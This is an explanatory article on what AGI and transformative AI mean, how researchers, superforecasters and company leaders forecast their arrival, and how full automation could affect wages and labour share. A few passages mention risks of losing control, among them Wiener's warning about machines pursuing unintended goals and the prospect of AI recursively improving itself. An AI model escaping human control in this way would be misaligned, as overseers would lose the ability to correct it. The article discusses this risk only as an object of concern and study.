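# Why the expectation of transformative AI causes so much concern about AGI

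## What people expect: AGI, transformative AI and the full automation of cognitive work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do roughly the full range of mental work that people do. Several large technology companies are trying to build it, and many researchers, economists and members of the public expect that somebody will succeed. That expectation makes some people fear for their jobs and wages, or for democracy once governments and firms can do without workers. Others fear that nobody will be able to control the machines, or that the wrong people will. These worries all start from a forecast about what AI will be able to do, but people define the terms used in that forecast differently, so those who seem to disagree about the future sometimes disagree only about a definition.

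### The terms, and where they come apart

The best-known definition of AGI comes from the 2018 Charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition uses the labour market as its measure. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists another kind, which requires a system to be able to form and pursue complex goals without people specifying the methods. That requirement probably matters more for fears about control than for fears about wages, since a program that does a lawyer's work strictly on instruction still competes with the lawyer.

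*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten broad abilities from a standard psychological model of human cognition, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and the tests are adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

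A later system that scored 100% would have something like the mind of a bright graduate who has never studied surgery or tax law. Hendrycks and colleagues would call it AGI, but it would at first fail the Charter's test, because a general education does not supply the know-how that most skilled jobs require. They accept this and describe their target as "human-level" and not "economy-level" AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) sets out both sides. A definition tied to work measures the consequence that society cares about, but economic value is not a property of a mind, and the definition mixes a claim about ability with a claim about what it costs to deploy. Both points seem right, so the economic definition describes intelligence poorly but captures fairly well what worries people about it.

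Transformative AI is a term for effects, whatever the machine is like inside. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and defined it as AI that sets off "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Open Philanthropy later stressed how extreme this is compared with ordinary talk of a "4th industrial revolution". Karnofsky also gave a more detailed version, with three descriptions of which any one is enough:

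- AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition;
- AI that can do, unaided and at a similar cost, the tasks behind most full-time jobs in the world as of 2016, or behind more than half of all wages;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other AI technology that drives such a transition by itself.

A system can therefore be transformative without being AGI. A system that could only read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even though it couldn't run a shop.

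AGI could also exist without transforming the world. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) treats AGI as a way of turning compute (computing capacity) into any kind of useful work. In his model, the amount of a given kind of work that gets done equals the human labour spent on it plus Q/α, where Q is the compute spent on it and α is the compute needed to reproduce one unit of human work. AGI exists once α is finite for every kind of work, even if it is enormous. If replacing one bookkeeper took a whole data centre, AGI in this sense would exist, but the world would look much as it did before.

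Superintelligence goes beyond AGI. Karnofsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field. A machine that did each office job only as well as a competent employee would be AGI but not superintelligent. Since September 2026 the word has also had a much broader official meaning in the United States. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for everything that US law calls artificial intelligence. That covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, presumably including spam filters. The technology industry mostly reserves the one-word form, "superintelligence", for machines that surpass people.

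Surveys of researchers use two other terms. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked when there would be high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour (FAOL), meaning that someone could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Respondents expected FAOL decades later than HLMI, even though the two sound like nearly the same event.

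### Why cognitive labour is the common core

Cognitive labour is paid work that consists mainly of thinking, writing, deciding or communicating. A machine that could do all of it, at a price employers would pay, would very likely meet the Charter's definition of AGI and Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI. It would also meet much of the definition of HLMI. AI could transform a society without taking over most people's work, for example through surveillance. But most of the economic and political worry is about a machine that could do all cognitive labour, because people displaced by earlier machines could move into work that those machines couldn't do.

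In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses farming to show step by step how workers have escaped automation. At first, better ploughs made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Then threshing machines and seed drills took over whole parts of the job, and the parts left to people became more valuable, because if machines do 90% of a task, a worker can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Eventually the combine harvester did nearly everything and farm employment collapsed. About 90% of Americans lived on farms some 250 years ago, compared with a low single-digit percentage today. The workers moved to factories and later to offices.

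That last move was possible because the farmhand could learn to operate a lathe, whereas the harvester could only cut wheat. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) describes general intelligence as a "meta-capability", a capacity that helps its owner acquire other capacities. Earlier machines replaced particular skills but not this capacity. AI that could do all cognitive labour would have it too, so it could also do the new jobs that normally appear when old ones go. Amodei therefore calls AI a "general labor substitute for humans". He adds that the breadth of the change also removes the option of moving to similar work. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law draw on similar abilities, so a graduate shut out of one field could until now try another, but this does not help if the jobs in all three disappear together.

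The effect on pay depends heavily on whether automation is full. If people still do about a tenth of a job because machines cannot, the farming story suggests that their pay may rise. By May 2026 Amodei was giving this possibility more attention. Fortune (2026) reported that he invoked the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency can increase demand for a thing, and Amdahl's law, a principle in computing that the slowest component limits the speed of the whole system. By this reasoning, the human part of a job becomes the bottleneck and keeps its value. His essay partly counters this by saying that AI companies look for the gaps in each model and train the next one to fill them, often within months. Whether they can continue until no gaps remain is an open empirical question that no definition of AGI settles.

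A more basic objection is that the concept of "general" intelligence is confused. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". The paper criticises this definition for measuring generality by humans and for leaving out physical tasks such as locomotion. The objection may well be fair as science, but it does less to weaken the argument about jobs, which only requires AI to be able to learn the occupations that displaced workers would otherwise move into. The omission of physical tasks matters more, because those workers could move into physical work. Amodei expects capable AI to speed up robotics, and thinks that physical work would give people some time, though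 perhaps not much.

### How the expectation grew

The idea that machines might replace human judgement as well as physical labour is older than the phrase "artificial intelligence". Norbert Wiener's letter to UAW President Walter Reuther (1949) warned the leader of the American car workers' union of the large-scale replacement of labour "on the level not of energy, but of judgment". Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the author of *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. A large corporation had asked for his advice on automatic control. He would have recommended a cheap, fast computer that took readings from sensors and drove the machinery, but he refused the work because he thought it would lead to "the factory without employees". He offered to help the union either share in making such machines and collect the profits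 for labour, or suppress the idea. He guessed that a crisis would come within ten to twenty years.

Little came of the appeal. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* records that more than a million American factory workers, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, lost their jobs to automation in a first wave from the 1960s. It also notes that automation has raised overall unemployment far less over the long run.

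By 1960 Wiener had a different worry, that machines might not do what their owners want. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after ten to twenty hours of learning. Such machines find strategies that nobody foresaw, and they act faster than people can follow, so criticism may arrive long after it could do any good. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt from making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. If we cannot step in once a machine has started, he wrote, we need to be certain beforehand that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire". He also saw a contradiction in wanting a slave who is both intelligent and subservient. Present-day concern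 about AGI still includes both this worry and the one in his letter to Reuther, which is about machines that do what their owners want.

For decades, only a small number of people held this expectation. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that in 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, anticipated machines that could substitute for any human function in an organisation, and discussed them in purely economic terms. This changed in the 2010s, when deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, succeeded and attracted investment. Karnofsky counted six well-funded AI laboratories founded between 2010 and 2016, among them DeepMind, which Google bought for $500 million, and OpenAI, whose backers had committed $1 billion. Even so, he claimed only that the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was "at least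 10%".

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gave anyone with a browser access to a fluent general-purpose system. AI Impacts found that researchers' forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. Chatbots were followed by agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision, first in programming. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that within two years models had gone from barely completing a line of code to writing all or nearly all of the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic.

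During 2026 the subject moved into ordinary politics. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described new principles at OpenAI that deal less with a future AGI and more with present problems. Giella reported that by December Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was warning against a "handover" of society to AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was asking Congress to ban superintelligence.

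### Three beliefs that concern requires

Someone who worries about AGI usually believes that people can build it (feasibility), that it will come into wide use (adoption), and that the result will be bad or beyond anyone's control (harm). People often treat an argument for one of these beliefs as an argument for all three.

The surveys deliberately separate feasibility from adoption. AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Restrepo makes the same distinction with the example of an AI therapist that matches the best human ones and is available at any hour, but needs too much compute to be practical. Even when AI is affordable, adoption can take time. Amodei expected AI to be technically able to do most or all jobs in much less than five years, but allowed one to five years for it to displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs, because firms are slow to change.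 Adoption matters most for fears about work. A single government or laboratory with a very capable system might be enough to justify fears about misuse or loss of control, especially if AI can speed up the development of better AI.

Harm does not follow from the other two, and the researchers surveyed did not assume that it did. AI Impacts asked them to suppose that HLMI would exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, across 2,704 responses, they gave 52% to good or extremely good outcomes, 21% to roughly neutral ones and 27% to bad or extremely bad ones, including 9% for extremely bad ones such as human extinction. These are quick answers to a very hard question, but they show that accepting the forecast does not settle whether the outcome will be good or bad.

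Two invented examples illustrate this. Ines runs the payroll of a hospital group and is convinced that within ten years AI will be able to do everything she and her managers do. She expects the hospitals to use it, but she also expects voters to tax the profits to fund pensions and a shorter working week, and engineers to keep the systems in check, so on the whole she looks forward to it. Tomasz, a structural engineer, accepts the same forecast of AI's abilities but expects his working life to change little, because he thinks building codes will still require a named person to sign the drawings and no insurer will cover a bridge without that signature.

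Neither Ines nor Tomasz is worried, and a new model that passed every professional examination would not worry them, because they already expect one. Ines might reconsider if owners of AI companies began to block the taxes she is counting on, and Tomasz might reconsider if his insurer offered a discount for leaving out the engineer.

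## Who expects it, and how soon

Company executives have a financial interest in optimism about AI, so researchers' forecasts are a better place to start. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results. Taken together, the respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines better and cheaper than people at every task, a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They gave full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation rather than every task, a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

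Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average curve crosses 50% in 2047, but the individual curves differ widely. Most respondents did not expect superintelligence to follow at once. The median answer was a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty.

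### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Since an occupation such as nursing is made up of tasks, full automation of labor (FAOL) should come no later than HLMI, or very soon after it. Yet in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers expected FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI. Individual respondents need not have contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts asked some people about HLMI (1,714 answered) and others about FAOL (774 answered).

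Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the cause, but they list differences between the two sets of questions. People who received the FAOL question first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last. Someone who has just pictured a midwife or a judge will probably base their date for full automation on that hardest case, whereas the phrase "every task" brings to mind a vaguer picture of very capable machines. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but the risk of war or collapse can hardly explain a gap of seven decades.

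A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents said how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and the other half said how probable the milestone was by a given year. The first wording put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second 34. The method of calculation matters too. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement calls. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* treats HLMI and FAOL as two phrasings of one question and gets a median of 2073, a date that neither group of respondents chose.

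Any single forecast year from such a survey is therefore a weak guide. A change between two surveys with the same wording is more informative, since any distortion from the wording should be about the same in both.

| Year of survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers hardly changed their expected date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but they pushed back their date for full automation of labor (FAOL) by 28 years. Later respondents also put 15 of the 18 specific tasks from the 2016 survey further off. Then, in the fourteen months around the release of ChatGPT, researchers moved both dates sharply earlier. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and titled its report *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

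Only 15% of the people contacted for the 2023 survey took part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues checked for this bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates, and that only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Enthusiasts are therefore unlikely to have dominated the sample, but most of the dates are quick estimates by people who rarely make such forecasts.

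### The experts and superforecasters of LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute began a newer survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in 2025. It repeatedly surveys the same group of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a verified record of unusually accurate predictions). AI researchers are a minority of the experts. *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks.

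The Forecasting Research Institute wrote a demanding definition of AGI for the eighth wave, in April and May 2026. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks. A system that beat nine in ten accountants, lawyers and programmers would still fail if it was a mediocre air traffic controller. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

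The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Those years apply only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which reaches 50% in the later 2050s. These figures are rough because medians from separate questions do not multiply exactly. The experts were also predicting a future vote of their own panel, which could come earlier or later than the technology itself. Such questions are easy to misreport, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had to be corrected over one.

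LEAP's AGI looks easier to achieve than HLMI in most respects, because its definition excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. Yet LEAP's experts in 2026 expected it later than AI researchers in 2023 had expected HLMI. The most likely reason is that the panel has many economists and policy researchers, who may be more aware of the obstacles between a working system and a product that does every desk job.

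The panel also rates AI's importance on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at Level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at Level 8 (the century), agriculture at Level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at Level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at Level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of Level 9 and an 11% chance of Level 10. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers.

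Levels 9 and 10 add up to 35%, a substantial chance of something on the scale of the agricultural revolution within fourteen years. This is higher than the roughly 20% chance these experts gave to AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may be statistical, because a few very high answers raise an average but not a median. The two answers are compatible in any case, since AI could transform society without being able to do every desk job.

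The 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered this question nine months earlier, in the summer of 2025, already had high expectations then and raised them modestly. The experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from technology of the decade to technology of the century, but 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

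The panel had completed two further waves by July 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panellists estimated the consequences of slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. Neither wave produced a new date for AGI.

### How METR's graph turns into dates

Many people who expect AGI within a few years point to a graph by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, an engineer at Google DeepMind writes that METR's benchmark introduced many people to the idea that AI will be a big deal.

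METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. Models usually succeed at tasks that take people a few minutes and fail more often as the tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an eight-hour horizon may spend only twenty minutes on a task that takes a person a full working day, whether it succeeds or fails.

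In March 2025, the best AI model had a time horizon of about one hour. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

If the horizon is H today and doubles every d months, then after t months it is H × 2^(t/d). With d = 3.6, it doubles 3.33 times a year, which is about a tenfold increase. Growing from 1 hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over the twenty months from March 2025 to November 2026. METR's estimate is somewhat faster, as can easily happen when a trend line is fitted to many models instead of drawn between two chosen points.

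A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Getting from 27 hours to 2,000 takes 6.2 more doublings, and the date this implies depends on the doubling time. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave three earlier doubling times, which allow a comparison:

| Doubling time | Period and source | Growth per year | Year-long tasks at 50% success |
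|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days | long-run average (ryan_greenblatt) | 3.3 times | mid-2030 |
| 185 days | 2024 (ryan_greenblatt) | 3.9 times | early 2030 |
| 135 days | 2025, up to August (ryan_greenblatt) | 6.5 times | spring 2029 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 (Kinniment and colleagues) | 10 times | autumn 2028 |

The dates in the last column are simple extrapolations, and all of them fall well before LEAP's 2050. Someone who believes that the trend will hold and that the tasks resemble real jobs will expect AI to do a year of an employee's work before the end of the decade.

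The trend may not continue. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It based this prediction on companies' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of a company's computing budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

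In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth in time horizons look more impressive than it was. It cannot explain the growth since March 2025, when the best models were already past 30 minutes.

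In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be as short as 12 or as long as 62. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months. It would be a larger problem if the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled, because this could distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

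It is much harder to settle whether the tasks resemble real jobs. METR's update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning works best in these fields because a computer can check the answers automatically, which it can't do for a personnel manager's decision about which of two quarrelling employees to move.

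*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of AI's time horizon with data on how AI performs in research work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or eighteen months at the current pace, so if both horizons grew equally fast, performance in real work would trail the benchmark by that long. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the dates in the table are a poor guide to when AI could replace an employee.

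### Forecasts that events overtook

In its spring 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked respondents to predict the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The institute noted that this was already within the range of the experts' and superforecasters' predictions, with more than seven months of the year left.

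The experts' forecast that the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in the 255 days to the end of December implies a doubling about every 216 days, close to the long-run average of 210. They forecast as though the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 would not last. They also gave AI a 50% chance of reaching eight hours at 80% success by 2030, while superforecasters gave it the same chance by 2028. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) wrote in October that a horizon of six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track. From there, even doubling every 210 days would bring the horizon to eight hours by the spring of 2027.

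Todd, who writes about AGI and sits on the LEAP panel, compared a range of forecasts with eighteen months of results. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, Todd had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists' forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

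Researchers misjudged mathematics most of all. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that researchers in the 2023 survey thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Their date was therefore about 2050, three years after their date for HLMI, even though HLMI by definition includes solving such problems. In AI Impacts' survey of late 2024, the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%, partly from a belief that exercises with known answers were much easier than finding something new.

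These results undermine one common reason for forecasting a long wait, the belief that AI can only recombine what people have already worked out. But they don't show that the other milestones will also arrive twenty-eight years early. Current training methods should do best in mathematics, because proofs are as easy to check as any intellectual work.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Some of the shortest forecasts depend on a feedback loop in which AI does AI research and so produces better AI researchers. On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of this loop at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the main estimate, that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz (2026),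 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and writes that the report moved many people towards earlier dates. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop running largely without people.) Two weeks later Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported on experts who thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

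Researchers disagree about whether AI that improves AI would lead to explosive growth, and their views differ partly by where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers. All agreed that recursive improvement was possible, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff see unreleased models and know how much of their own work AI already does, but they also work among people who have bet their careers on rapid progress. The interviews cannot show whether this inside knowledge or the influence of colleagues matters more.

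### Company leaders and the public

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), reports that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. That meant 2030 at the latest, twenty years before the LEAP experts' median. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has described superintelligence as "in sight", which Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts with LEAP's slower forecasts. The 2027 in the scenario's title was the year Kokotajlo and colleagues thought most likely for AGI. Their median dates were later because their forecasts also included a long tail of slower possibilities.

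The *State of AI Report 2026*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that the report gives no definition, so nobody will be able to say at the end of 2027 whether the prediction came true.

Company leaders' predictions for particular years have often been wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists three misses for 2025. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human, Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce, and Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code. Amodei seems to have been early by months, given how much code AI was writing at Anthropic by January 2026. Todd suggests that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to eighteen. By Todd's count, the leaders were a little too optimistic over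 this period, while superforecasters and the public were much too cautious. An eighteen-month record of short-term predictions is not much evidence about a date like 2030, but it makes the leaders' forecasts harder to dismiss as salesmanship.

The public expects less from AI than experts do. Its average on the Technological Richter Scale was 7.25 in 2026, almost unchanged from 7.18 the year before, while the averages for experts and superforecasters rose. The public also expects AI to take longer to manage long tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey wave, the public's median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

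## What full automation would do to wages and to workers' share of income

In economic models where machines can do every job, wages can rise even as the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60. If it later produces 1,000 and workers receive 90, wages have risen by half while the labour share has fallen from 60% to 9%. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as factories, software and computer chips.

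American workers' share of income fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to official figures cited in *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026). Average real wages grew over the same period. Full automation would reduce workers' share much further, and economists disagree about whether wages would rise or collapse as that happened.

### Why partial automation can raise pay

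Economists usually model automation task by task. Selling bread, for example, takes mixing, baking, driving and bookkeeping, and if a machine does the mixing, people still do the other tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks all tasks by how much computing a machine needs to perform them. Machines can do every task up to a certain point in the ranking, and automation raises that point. The tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the others.

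Automation affects pay in two ways. It makes the tasks left to people more valuable, as in Amodei's farming example, which economists call the productivity effect. If a machine mixes dough for ten times as many loaves, the bakery needs more drivers to deliver them. But there is also a displacement effect, because the people who used to mix dough now look for work as drivers, which holds drivers' pay down.

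AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) illustrates the productivity effect with the price of corn. American farms sell corn for about 10 cents a pound, but a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4, because most of the price pays for transport, storage, processing and shops, which still need people. Similarly, although computers are everywhere, business spending on computer equipment and software peaks at around 4% of GDP. The commentary concludes that workers should hope AI is vastly better than they are at whatever it takes over, because software that is only slightly cheaper than a clerk replaces the clerk without making anything much cheaper for anyone else.

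As automation spreads, the displacement effect gets stronger because more people compete for fewer tasks. Korinek and Suh's formula captures both effects by setting the wage at ((1 − Φ) × Y/L)^(1/σ), where Φ is the share of tasks automated, Y/L is output per worker and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Automation raises Y/L but lowers 1 − Φ. The table applies the formula to one of their examples, in which the supply of machines is ten times the supply of workers and the tasks are strong complements (σ = 0.2).

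| Share of tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 70% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In this example, wages rise almost sevenfold, then lose about 85% of their value as automation goes from 82% to 91% of tasks. Machines make up ten-elevenths, or 91%, of the combined supply of human and machine labor. Once less than one-eleventh of tasks are left to people alone, there are more workers than those tasks need. The surplus workers have to compete with machines, and from then on every worker earns exactly what a machine earns.

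The numbers are invented, and the strong complementarity makes the fall in wages unusually abrupt. But in this model, wages rise and then fall as automation advances whenever the supply of machines is fixed. Workers whose pay has risen through decades of automation therefore cannot infer that further automation will raise it again.

### Why AGI would take over all the essential work

Restrepo asks where wages end up if AGI exists and compute keeps growing without limit. He models work as X = L + Q/α, where L is human labour, Q is compute, and α units of compute do the same work as one unit of labour. For physical work, Q also includes the energy that machines need.

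Even with AGI, what gets automated depends on whether the work is a bottleneck. Bottleneck work must expand or become ever more valuable for the economy to keep growing. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people, moving goods, doing science and keeping order. He calls all other work supplementary, including crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics. An economy could grow a thousandfold with the same number of potters, and pots would not become extremely expensive. Restrepo concludes that compute will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may be left to people.

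This seems to contradict the theory of comparative advantage. The nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. By analogy, people should be able to keep the tasks in which AI's lead is smallest.

Suppose AI generates all the electricity and people do all the repairs to the grid. When compute grows a thousandfold, AI can generate a thousand times as much electricity, but the number of repairers stays the same. New power stations are useless until more lines are repaired, so the value of repairs rises until it is worth using compute for them too. People can still repair lines, but machines will repair them as well. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's example requires only one of the two countries to specialise. When one partner is much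 larger than the other, it produces both goods, and its costs determine their relative price.

Wages also depend on how much compute it takes to replace a worker. A repairer who does one unit of work frees α units of compute for other uses. The wage is therefore A × α, where A is the value of what one unit of compute can produce. If the compute that could replace a repairer rents for $30 an hour, no employer will pay the repairer more than that. If one employer paid only $20, a rival could offer $25 and still save $5 on compute. So wages do not fall to zero as long as compute has other valuable uses.

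Where potters and waiters keep their jobs, it is because they earn less than the compute needed to replace them would cost. If they earned more, automating their work would save money. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, presents the survival of such work as the reassuring half of Restrepo's argument, but that survival depends on low wages.

### The ceiling on workers' share

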